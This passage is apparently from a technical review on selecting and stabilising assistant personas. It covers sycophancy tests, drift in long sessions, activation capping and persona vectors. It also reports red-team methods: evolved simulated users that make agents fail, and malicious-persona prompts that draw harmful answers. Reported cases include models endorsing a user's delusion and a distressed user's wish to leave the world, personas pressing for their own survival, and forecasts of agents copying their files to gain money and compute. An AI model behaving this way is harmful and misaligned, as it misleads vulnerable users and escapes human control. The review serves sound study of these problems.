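Pareto selection needs no weights. It removes a persona only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A persona with an accuracy of 0.80 and an approval rate of 0.55 would be removed because B beats it. None of the original four beats another on both scores, so all of them survive. The survivors show which trade-offs are possible, but they always include D because it has the highest approval. The rule also removes fewer personas as more scores are added. Among 100 personas with unrelated scores, about 5 survive on average with two scores, 14 with three and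 44 with five.

An accuracy floor of 0.80 removes C and D, however high their approval, and B has the highest approval of the personas that remain. The floor has to apply to accuracy under pressure, since sycophantic personas can do as well as others on neutral questions. The test also needs enough questions. C's true accuracy is 0.75, but on a test of 100 questions it would reach 0.80 by luck about 15 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions, this would almost never happen.

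Even with a well-measured accuracy floor, continued selection will push the population down towards the floor if approval keeps rising as accuracy falls. The floor should therefore be a level of accuracy the developer would accept in the final product. B also gives in to mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, which an accuracy floor doesn't address directly. A second limit, requiring personas to agree with mistaken users no more than 20 per cent of the time, would leave only A.

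### TIPER as an example of a gate

A gate rejects any candidate that breaks a rule, however well it scores. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* uses a gate in TIPER, its method for evolving simulated users that make an agent fail. Without the gate, the search could produce users who change their goal or get the facts of the task wrong, so that even a good agent would fail.

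For telephone support, TIPER's separate sets for searching, ranking and final testing contain 30, 30 and 54 tasks.

1. On the search set, a rewritten persona goes forward only if the agent does worse with it than with its parent on the same ten tasks.
2. On the ranking set, two judge models read the failed conversations, and TIPER rejects a persona if the simulated user made a severe error in more than 5 per cent of them. Pareto selection then compares the remaining personas task by task and keeps at most three, so that personas exposing different weaknesses can survive together. After 15 rounds, TIPER picks the one with which the agent has the lowest average score.
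3. On the test set, the agent has three new conversations per task with that persona.

The gate never adds points to the fitness score, so a persona can't make up for breaking the task by causing more failures.

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, success on the test set fell in all twelve settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent intervals for banking, retail and airline tasks include zero, so those three drops could be due to chance.

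The researchers also compared TIPER with five other kinds of simulated user, using two agents in four domains. These included an emotional customer and a version of Persona Policies that pursued the same goal as TIPER. Critical errors by the simulated user appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of the failures TIPER found, and in up to 21.4 per cent of those the alternatives found. The rate for the alternatives was below 5 per cent in 34 of 40 results, so they usually made few critical errors too.

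The models that judged these errors also operated the gate during the search, which could make TIPER look better than it is. More convincingly, people who did not know the automatic verdicts reviewed 150 failures that the judges had accepted and found the task valid in 148.

The gate also made the search more effective. GPT-5.4's success on telephone support tasks dropped by 25.3 points with the gate and by 10.5 without it. The researchers suggest that personas which succeed by breaking particular tasks don't carry over to new tasks.

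For an assistant, approval could replace agent failure as the fitness score, and the tests of yielding and updating could form the gate. During the search, TIPER's judges examine only failed conversations, because only those add to a simulated user's fitness. The equivalent for an assistant would be to check the answers that users rated most highly.

### Splitting a training reward into separate terms

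Training can separate the same kinds of failure. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single reward score cannot distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that ignores evidence. They built 800 groups of examples, each with one question and two sets of evidence supporting opposite answers. In each group, the user always presses for the same answer, speaking in a role such as a student, a professional or a Nobel laureate. When the evidence supports the other answer, the model has to resist the user and follow the evidence.

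The reward for factual questions has five terms:

$$R = \alpha R_q + \beta R_c + \gamma R_p + \varepsilon R_{pos} - \delta R_g$$

- $R_p$ rewards staying close to the answer the model gave to the same evidence without pressure.
- $R_c$ rewards reaching the conclusion that the evidence supports.
- $R_{pos}$ gives an additional reward for taking the evidence's side when it contradicts the user.
- $R_g$ penalises vague hedging and endorsement of the user's opinion.
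- $R_q$ rewards factual correctness in mathematics and physics.

The last penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so the other terms have to outweigh it in those cases.

Removing each reward term in turn mostly damaged the behaviour it was meant to control. Without $R_g$, for example, the measure of generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.287 while the other measures barely changed. Most of the reward and most of these measures came from the same small language model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, so training may partly have fitted that model's quirks.

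Results on a separate test are better evidence, because the user suggested a wrong answer within the question, a form of pressure absent from the training. After training, five models followed the suggestion 15.9 to 16.9 percentage points less often, but they still followed it between 53 and 64 per cent of the time.

Mohsin and colleagues report one exception in a further test of pressure hidden in a story. When users described their emotional investment in an opinion, the model's shift under pressure rose very slightly, from 0.0698 to 0.0706. A more important limit, stated in the paper's conclusion, is that the training did not reduce moral sycophancy or acceptance of a user's framing of a problem.

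The paper's "context faithfulness" score is also hard to interpret. The main text treats a higher score as better, but the appendix treats it as a sign that the model ignores context. In a check, artificial replies that always agreed with the user scored 0.748, and those that resisted all pressure scored 0.001. The reported rise in this score therefore can't count as an improvement.

A persona search could use the same five terms without retraining the model. The experiment still combines them in a weighted sum, with the problems that brings, but a developer could instead keep them separate and set a limit on each. None of the terms measures approval, so the experiment doesn't show how to balance accuracy against being liked.

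### Signs that personas are gaming the test

In an early training run by Mohsin and colleagues, the average reply shrank to fewer than 60 tokens (words or parts of words), and many replies were just short hedges. Their rewards were low and nearly equal, so the model had no signal to learn from. One remedy was to give no reward for replies under 60 words. A persona search can stall in the same way if every persona gets the same score by hedging, so it is worth tracking whether replies get shorter and the share of "uncertain" answers grows.

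A more serious sign is approval that keeps rising while accuracy on held-out questions stays flat or falls. The developer can check for this during the search with a separate monitoring set, so that the final test set stays unused. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 80 per cent, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a one-point fall between two generations could easily be chance, but a steady decline over several generations is a reason to stop the search.

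Rising disagreement between judges is another warning. Some disagreement is normal. In Islam and colleagues' study, the two main judges disagreed on at least one of three labels in about a fifth of cases. The developer should therefore measure disagreement on the starting personas and watch for an increase. If the judge that sets the fitness score rates each generation higher, but a judge from another company doesn't, the personas have probably adapted to the first judge's preferences.

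Two judges can also share a bias and agree on a wrong verdict. Batzner and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. A developer can at least show people a sample of replies with the correct answers, including some replies on which the judges agreed.

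## Checking that a selected persona stays stable in use

Fitness tests are usually short because a search has to run them thousands of times. The selected persona may be used in conversations that last for hours, with users who are distressed or who want to know whether the model is conscious. It may also be used for an agent that edits files and runs commands for thousands of steps, while software replaces older parts of the conversation with summaries. Later, the developer may update the underlying model and keep the persona's text. A high score on short tests is weak evidence of how the persona will behave under any of these conditions.

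### Drift and wanted adaptation

Some changes in a persona during a conversation are desirable. An assistant should speak more gently to a user who mentions a death in the family, and it should drop a conclusion when the user gives good evidence against it. But starting to endorse false claims after forty friendly messages is persona drift. Before testing, the developer should write down which traits may vary with the user. Tone and length usually can, but honesty and the refusal of harmful requests should not.

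Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, make a similar distinction about an assistant's record of its user. They use "persona drift" for errors in that record, not for changes in the assistant's own character. Their system keeps evidence from the current turn separate from the lasting record, which it revises only when a preference seems to have really changed. For example, it would not record a user as vegetarian because they ordered one salad.

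### Instructions that lose their influence

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, showed that a system prompt can lose its effect within eight rounds of conversation. They had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and one to be joyful. To test the first copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question and had it answer that instead. A small program scored the answer, in the French example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

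Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen, apparently by picking up the style of the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text as it writes. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model writes token $t$, a system prompt of $n$ tokens receives the share

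$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}$$

If the model spread its attention evenly, the share going to a 200-token prompt would fall smoothly, from 20 per cent after 1,000 tokens to 5 per cent after 4,000. In the part of a smaller Llama model that Li and colleagues plotted, the share stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns, so dilution by length cannot be the whole explanation. They observed only that attention to the prompt and persona stability decline together. However, raising the model's attention to the prompt balanced stability and performance better than two other remedies, which gives some support to the hypothesis that lost attention causes the loss of stability.

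*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises later studies, which also found that models follow instructions less well as conversations get longer and eventually return to their default way of responding. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers prompted three models to be sarcastic or cold for 100 turns. The sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially in two of the models, and the cold ones became warmer in all three. Both moved towards each model's default. A persona selected for its frankness might likewise return towards a more agreeable default.

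### The Assistant Axis

The default persona can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They used another model to discard answers that were out of role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most.

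The main direction was much the same in all three models. Fantastical characters lay at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other, and the default Assistant was close to the professional extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles:

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{roles}}$$

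The position of a reply's activations along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character. Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of an economist, pushed it away from the Assistant end and asked where it came from. It claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

To study drift, the researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same with each of the three models that played the user.

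These shifts depend on what users say as well as on the length of the conversation. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model tended to be far from the Assistant when users disclosed personal matters or demanded that it reflect on its own nature. Practical questions kept it near, and in one conversation they brought it back after a prompt had made it play a criminal. A stability test of forty coding questions could therefore miss drift that a single emotional message would reveal.

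Distance from the Assistant is also only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. Qwen's distance from the Assistant after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons complied with harmful requests more often.

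### Limiting activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with "activation capping", which stops activations from falling below a chosen point on the axis. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the limit, the rule is

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\; 0)$$

With a lower limit of 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5, and one at 7 is unchanged. The best limit was close to the Assistant's typical position, and the method worked only when applied to several layers of the model at once.

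Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen and Llama on prompts that assign a malicious persona to obtain harmful answers. Across the three models, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no reported overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a cut of that size, roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the prompts would still produce harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also chose the setting after comparing many on these measures, so its balance of safety and capability may look slightly better than it is, as a search winner's score does.

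The replayed conversations are more relevant to sycophancy. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are selected examples with simulated users, and none of the three models was among the most capable at the time.

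Capping requires access to a model's activations, which most companies that build on someone else's model don't have. It also stabilises the default Assistant, which may not be the persona that a search selected. A blunt persona could differ from the default and still be stable, and capping would then push it towards a character the developer had rejected. To protect such a persona, a developer would have to measure that persona's normal range and set the limit there.

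### Long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues looked for drift in real work. Programmers and other users donated 57 long sessions with coding agents. The researchers used one session, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, to compare 23 models from 10 organisations.

At 12 points in the session, Ding and colleagues copied the context, told the model to set the task aside, asked it an unrelated question and discarded the copy, so the questions could not affect the session or one another. One of the five main questions was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored each answer from 0, for an outright personal preference, to 3, for a reply in the usual assistant manner, such as "I don't have preferences". The researchers repeated the questions after meaningless filler of the same length and subtracted the score after the real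 session from the score after the filler. A positive difference means the real session moved the model away from the assistant manner.

The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
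| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Ding and colleagues call the stability of Opus 4.1 an important open question. It may have seemed stable partly because it already expressed preferences after the filler, so its score had little room to fall. Llama's result is better evidence of stability because its score started high.

The scale also measures something narrower than character. Answering "Python" instead of "I don't have preferences" is not evidence that a model has become less honest or more compliant. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly drifted, and answers to simple factual questions showed essentially no drift. There were some practical effects, for example on length. When Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction, typical replies were 1.5 to 10 times as long after real sessions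 as after filler.

The size of the average effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had a mean gap of 0.165 when scored by the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and their combined estimate was 0.037. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. In the comparison of 23 models, each model continued a session that Claude had written, so the result for a GPT or Gemini model shows how it reacts to Claude's transcript. It might drift differently in a session of its own.

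Much of the drift appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated one, had about the same effect as the real history. Working text in general seems to cause the drift, so a developer could detect much of it without running a session for hours.

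### Summaries and reminders

When a session outgrows the model's context, the software usually condenses the older material into a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction had no clear effect on drift, even though it removes most of the text that caused it. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.019. Since a small amount of almost any working text can cause drift, the summary and the work that follows are probably enough to maintain it.

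A single reminder worked much better. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens to tell the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and to show it a one-line answer. In a test on ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. In longer runs, the reminder still worked about a hundred messages later, while restating the session's original goal lost its effect.

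However, the reminder nearly gives the model the answers to the test. A model that has just been told it has no preferences will say so when asked for its favourite language. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit came from any orderly interruption. Giving the same instruction twice, without the demonstration, scored 2.99. On four strict output formats, the reminder and an unrelated exchange helped about equally. The experiment therefore shows that a reminder can restore the behaviour it describes, but not that it restores the rest of a persona, such as a willingness to correct the user.

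Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen's activations back towards the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. The activations moved as intended, but the answers did not become more assistant-like. The two groups may have measured different kinds of drift. The intervention may also have been too weak, because it changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed to change several.

### When models talk to each other

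Many stability tests use a language model to play the user, and that model can influence the persona. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into an embedding and compared where the conversations ended.

Copies of the same model tended to reach similar end states whatever the topic, and these end states differed between models. Ko and Geiping found the same pattern when they stopped assigning sides in the debates and when they repeated some of the debates. They cite an earlier and more extreme case from Anthropic, in which over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages.

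With different partners, the models usually moved towards each other. Let $\mathbf{s}_A$ and $\mathbf{s}_B$ be the end points that models A and B reach when talking to themselves, and let $\mathbf{m}_A$ be the point that A reaches when talking to B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(\mathbf{m}_A - \mathbf{s}_A)\cdot(\mathbf{s}_B - \mathbf{s}_A)}{\lVert \mathbf{s}_B - \mathbf{s}_A \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means no movement towards B's usual end point, and 1 means movement all the way along that line. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Some of this pull would appear even if partners had no influence, because $\mathbf{s}_A$ varies by chance and a second run tends to land nearer the middle, where other models lie. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

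Changes in style support the idea that models influence their conversation partners. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does, and the partners of GPT-4o mini and two other models became more flattering. Stated opinions followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often became more neutral, while Grok could hold a strong position throughout.

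A flattering simulated user could make a stable persona look sycophantic, and a stubborn one could make a weak persona look firm. Developers should use several models as simulated users and include some conversations with people.

### Persona vectors

Drift along the Assistant Axis shows that a model has left its default character but not which trait has changed. Persona vectors are more specific. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 with an automated method that starts from a written definition of a trait and finds its direction $\mathbf{v}$ by the subtraction described earlier. To monitor the trait, a developer calculates the position of each reply along that direction:

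$$s = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

If $s$ rises along a sycophancy vector during a conversation, the model may be becoming more sycophantic.

The same measurement works during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts each direction once, before fine-tuning, and then locates every saved version of the model on the same scale. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Investigates How Large Language Models Develop a Character*, persona vectors can also flag training examples likely to instil an unwanted trait, including some that a judge model had missed.

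A developer can correct a shift by subtracting the vector while the model writes. Another method, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Since the added vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build the trait into the parameters. Anthropic's researchers found that both methods worked, but subtracting the vector after training made the model less capable.

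Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three small models, using training data designed to make them sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. Without steering, the models showed the trained trait 89 to 100 per cent of the time. Even the strongest steering left sycophancy at 28 to 76 per cent. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

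Refusals of harmful requests did change. Steering against invented facts cut the success of one set of attacks from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent in a Qwen model, although most of the invention remained. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that varied by safety test. In the Llama model, the success of the same attacks rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly on another test. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise. The large ones show that correcting one trait can alter another. *VSPO* (2026) also warns that steering depends heavily on how the developer builds the vector and how strongly they apply it.

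Persona vectors are therefore more useful for flagging a possible persona failure than for confirming one. Reading them at every reply takes little compute, and a sudden change in the readings can trigger a proper test of behaviour.

### A stability check

A developer can combine these methods into one procedure, which needs access to activations only for the optional monitoring.

1. **Baseline.** Measure the final persona in new conversations, using the rates of yielding to pressure and updating on evidence from the fitness test. Repeat the measurements to learn how much they vary by chance. Questionnaire scores make poor probes because they can change with the order of the items.
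2. **Conversations.** Include ordinary tasks, emotional conversations, questions about the model's nature and long sessions with tools. Some sessions should pass through at least one compaction.
3. **Probes by turn number.** Copy the conversation at turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, for example, ask the test questions on the copy and then discard it. Do the same after neutral filler of equal length, to separate the effect of the content from that of length.
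4. **A limit for action.** Decide in advance how much change is acceptable and what happens beyond it, such as inserting a reminder, starting a new conversation or rejecting the persona.
5. **Retest.** Repeat the check after every update to the model, and after changes to the tools, the memory or the way the software writes summaries.

The limit should be larger than the random variation. Suppose the persona yields to a mistaken user in 10 per cent of 200 new conversations and in 20 per cent of another 200 at turn 20. The standard error of the difference is

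$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

so the rise of 10 percentage points is nearly three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. With only 50 conversations at each point, the standard error would be 7 points and the same rise could easily be noise. The number of comparisons matters too. Four kinds of conversation, five turn numbers and three traits make 60 comparisons, and about three of them would appear significant at the 5 per cent level even if nothing had changed. The developer should confirm any alarm on fresh conversations before acting on it.

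The results for successive models show why the retest is necessary. In Ding and colleagues' tests on ten sessions, the gap rose from 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, and fell from 0.49 for GPT-5.5 to 0.01 for GPT-6. In either case, a developer who relied on a check of the older model would have been badly wrong about the newer one. Developers also need to extract persona vectors again when they replace the underlying model, because each set of directions is specific to one model.

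### Making stability part of fitness

A search could also select for stability directly, but the amount of change between early and late turns is a bad score for it. In this table of invented figures for four personas, each pair gives the rate at turn 1 and at turn 30.

| Persona | Yields to pressure | Updates on good evidence | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flatterer | 80% → 80% | 60% → 60% | 0 points |
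| Stubborn | 2% → 2% | 5% → 5% | 0 points |
| Drifting | 10% → 35% | 60% → 55% | 30 points |
| Mostly steady | 12% → 15% | 60% → 58% | 5 points |

Applying the fitness test's limits at a late turn is better than selecting for the least change. Selecting for the least change would favour the flatterer and the stubborn persona equally, and both are worse than the mostly steady one. If a persona at turn 30 may yield at most 20 per cent of the time and must update at least 50 per cent of the time, only the mostly steady persona passes.

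Training for consistency carries the same danger. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a training objective that penalises drift at every turn of a simulated dialogue. The objective moves the model's internal state towards the response that fits the persona and away from the alternatives. This suits a fictional character with fixed opinions, but an assistant's correct answer can change when the user supplies new facts. The training data would have to mark the revised answer as the right one, or the objective would teach the model to ignore the evidence. Ma and colleagues' training against yielding to pressure often made updating worse, which suggests that this risk is realistic.

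Long tests take a lot of computation, since a 30-turn conversation needs 30 replies and the model processes a longer history each time. During the search, a developer could put a short stretch of real working text or an emotional exchange before some test questions, and save the full check for the finalists. To test updating, the developer should place the same piece of evidence at turn 2 in some conversations and at turn 30 in others, which would show whether a persona becomes harder to correct as a conversation goes on.

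## Selection by users, markets and training data after release

After a persona is released, users as well as its developer influence whether it spreads. Users choose which conversations to publish and which assistants to pay for, and companies train later models on text that includes some of those conversations. These choices could make some personas more common without anyone intending it. Most of the evidence for this comes from forum posts and press reports, so it is much weaker than the evidence on deliberate searches.

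### Public discussion and later training data

Raymond Douglas, a researcher at the group ACS, set out the argument in a short forum post. LessWrong's *LLM Personas* index lists it as "Selection Pressures on LM Personas", dated 28 March 2025.

A language model can write as many characters, and which one it writes as depends on the prompt, subtler cues in the conversation and what the training text makes easy to write. People tend to post examples of the characters that surprise them. These posts enter later training data, and other users learn from them what to expect from a chatbot and what to ask it for. Douglas argues that both effects make the same characters more likely to appear again.

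Douglas's main examples are Sydney and Nova. Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. He reports that Meta's Llama models can reproduce it and that people try to bring it out. Nova is a name that AI agents seemed unusually likely to use when telling users they wanted to survive and spread word of their existence.

These anecdotes are better evidence of inheritance than of selection. A Llama model can imitate Sydney, as it can imitate Barack Obama, because it was trained on a lot of relevant text. To show that public attention makes a persona more common, someone would have to measure how often successive models produce it unprompted, and Douglas gives no such figures.

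He also imagines a quiet counterpart to Nova, called Stella, which believes it is conscious but denies it and asks the user to delete the conversation. If Nova and Stella each appeared in 10,000 conversations, and users published one in 100 of Nova's but only one in 10,000 of Stella's, the public record would contain 100 Novas and one Stella. If later models learned from that record, Nova might really become more common. But Nova would look more common even if no model learned from the posts, so a large number of published cases can't show that selection has occurred.

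Douglas also suggests a cause of sycophancy unrelated to approval. The model may be predicting what sort of character would be talking to this user, and people often talk to others who share their views. This is a conjecture, though it would fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a profile of the user increases agreement while a profile of someone else hardly does.

### Personas that users pass on

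Adele Lopez described a more direct route in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after looking through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand. From about April 2025, users reported that they had "awakened" a character in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many of these characters wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. Some users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Others made "spores", collections of text meant to restore one particular persona.

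Lopez tried a few seeds in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and they produced the expected kind of persona about half the time. This is the closest the post comes to a measurement. The rest of its evidence is a set of striking cases, which cannot show how common such personas were. Lopez thinks most of them harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but describes others as harmless. The surge seems to have begun before OpenAI's overly flattering update of late April 2025, so the update probably did not start it.

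One commenter objected that these users may have believed they were helping a sentient being, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism and not the result of a parasite. The text gets copied whatever the motive, but the motive matters for predicting which seeds will spread, because that requires knowing which features make people share them. In the terms of the Price equation, this means measuring the covariance between those features and the number of copies, which Lopez did not attempt.

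In *Persona Parasitology*, published in February 2026, Douglas asks what to expect if the comparison with parasites is right. He argues that the underlying pattern of information is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. In the terms used for persona searches, the pattern is the genotype and the persona is the phenotype. A sincerely kind persona could therefore come from a pattern that harms its users as it spreads.

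Biological parasites that need their host for a long time tend to do it less harm. By analogy, Douglas expects personas that depend on a long private relationship to be fairly mild, because a user in hospital stops chatting. Personas that spread through users' posts could be more harmful, and those that spread through training data could be the most harmful, since the user only has to upload the text once. He makes four predictions:

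1. Distinct strains will appear within about a year, each suited to one way of spreading.
2. Features that help personas spread, such as a wish for continuity and campaigning for AI rights, will persist, while decorative ones such as spirals will change.
3. If companies suppress these personas, subtler versions will emerge within months.
4. Harm will divide into very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between.

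Douglas considers the first prediction the easiest to refute. He would count it against the theory if the personas still looked alike in late 2026, or if single personas often spread by several routes. It is now late 2026, but a fair test requires two surveys that use the same method, and Lopez's hand-picked cases are a poor baseline.

There is some evidence against the third prediction. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, an April 2026 post, OpenAI suppressed the spread of awakened personas by training its models against them, sending suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The post does not report that subtler personas then spread. But removing GPT-4o also removed the model on which these personas did best, so this was not a clean test of whether they would evolve to evade suppression. The post also warns that suppression worked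 only because OpenAI controlled the model and other developers did not offer the personas a refuge.

### Agents that could copy their own files

Both of these routes need people to spread the text. *Personality Self-Replicators*, published in March 2026 by a forum author called eggsyntax, considers agents that might spread their own text without people. Programs such as OpenClaw run an agent whose character comes from about 50 kilobytes of text files, while a separate language model generates its responses. The parameters of a large model can take up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much. An agent could therefore copy its personality far more easily than a model could copy itself.

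If such copies spread without human control, those best at finding money and computing power would become more common, and edits to their files would supply variation. The post compares the likely harm, including scams and spam, to that of computer viruses. This is a forecast, and the post gives no example of an agent population that had spread this way. It also describes the agents' abilities as uncertain.

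The files also don't contain the whole persona. The simulated telecom customer described earlier lost most of its effect when another model played it, and an agent that switched models might change in the same way.

The April experiment tested whether a persona could survive such a move with help. Researchers trained GPT-4o (the parent) to adopt an awakened persona from Reddit, then let the persona guide the training of a fresh copy of GPT-4o (the offspring), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 assisting. Ordinary GPT-4o, the parent and the offspring each rated the awakened identity and six others from −2 to 2, without a persona prompt. The awakened identity's rating minus the average of the others was −1.08 in ordinary GPT-4o, 0.88 in the parent and 1.38 in the offspring.

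In a second test, the parent had to distinguish its own answers from the offspring's when both had the persona prompt. It chose correctly in 29 of 50 pairs, which is compatible with guessing but also with a true success rate of about 70 per cent. It also picked the answers of ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt as its own in 39 of 50 pairs, so its failure to distinguish the offspring's answers is weak evidence of faithful copying. The ratings are better evidence that the persona had passed into the new model's parameters. The experiment tested inheritance but not selection, because it had no competing population.

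### Buyers as a source of selection

The economist Tyler Cowen applies the idea of selection pressure to markets in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. When a model pleases its buyers, its maker earns money to produce more models like it. Cowen expects this to favour both usefulness and sycophancy, and says both are already visible.

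Cowen nevertheless considers consumer selection fairly benign, because he sees no equivalent in it of a problem from biology. A preference for unfaithful men can spread even though it harms the women who have it, if their sons inherit the unfaithfulness and father many children. Cowen worries more about military buyers, who he expects will favour obedience, including obedience to bad orders.

Cowen offers no data, and the conclusion depends on buyers noticing what is good for them, which is hard when an assistant confirms their mistakes. If Lopez is right about Spiral Personas, they resemble the case Cowen rules out, because users helped spread something that harmed them.

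Small differences in user satisfaction could lead to large differences in user numbers. Suppose two assistants start with equal numbers of users and gain no new ones. If one keeps 92 per cent of its users each month and the other keeps 90, the first will have about 57 per cent of the remaining users after a year and 69 per cent after three. The result is the same whether the extra users stay for accuracy or for flattery. But the next model inherits the advantage only if the company preserves whatever made people stay, and the company may misjudge what that was.

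### Do these routes count as evolution?

The table applies the three conditions for evolution to each route.

| Route | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal reproduction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public discussion and training data | Models produce many characters | Later models can imitate earlier personas | Plausible but unmeasured | Anecdotes |
| Prompts that users share | People and chatbots write new versions | Partial, since seeds often fail | Likely but unmeasured | Hand-collected cases and one informal trial |
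| Agents that copy their files | Edits to the files | Probably good on the same model, weaker on another | Not yet observed | Forecast |
| Consumer choice | Products and updates differ | Depends on what companies keep | Products gain and lose users | Usage figures that do not isolate the persona |

Shared prompts come closest to meeting all three conditions. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objected that personas do not evolve, because training produces them and computers copy a model's parameters without errors. This is a good objection to treating the parameters as what evolves, but it applies less to prompts, which people copy and alter.

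Another objection is that a chatbot that can predict what will persuade its audience can write a better message directly, without waiting for selection. *Persona Parasitology* concedes that this could make adaptation faster and more directed than in biology. A reply in the discussion suggests that prediction and selection can act together, as in human culture, where people reasoned about some improvements but also kept many food preparation methods without knowing why they worked. Selection could also work where deliberate planning would fail. For example, if companies learned to detect hostile intentions, sincerely friendly personas that happened to spread well would still pass the check.

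In *Optimisation* (May 2026), Douglas notes that behaviour guided by prediction tends to carry over to new situations, while behaviour shaped by selection often does not. This difference could help researchers tell the two processes apart. If a website blocked a common type of seed, a chatbot that planned its messages should be able to change its approach at once, whereas unplanned spread should stop until someone happened to post a version that got through. Researchers could compare the two patterns if they had dated copies of the prompts.

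### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

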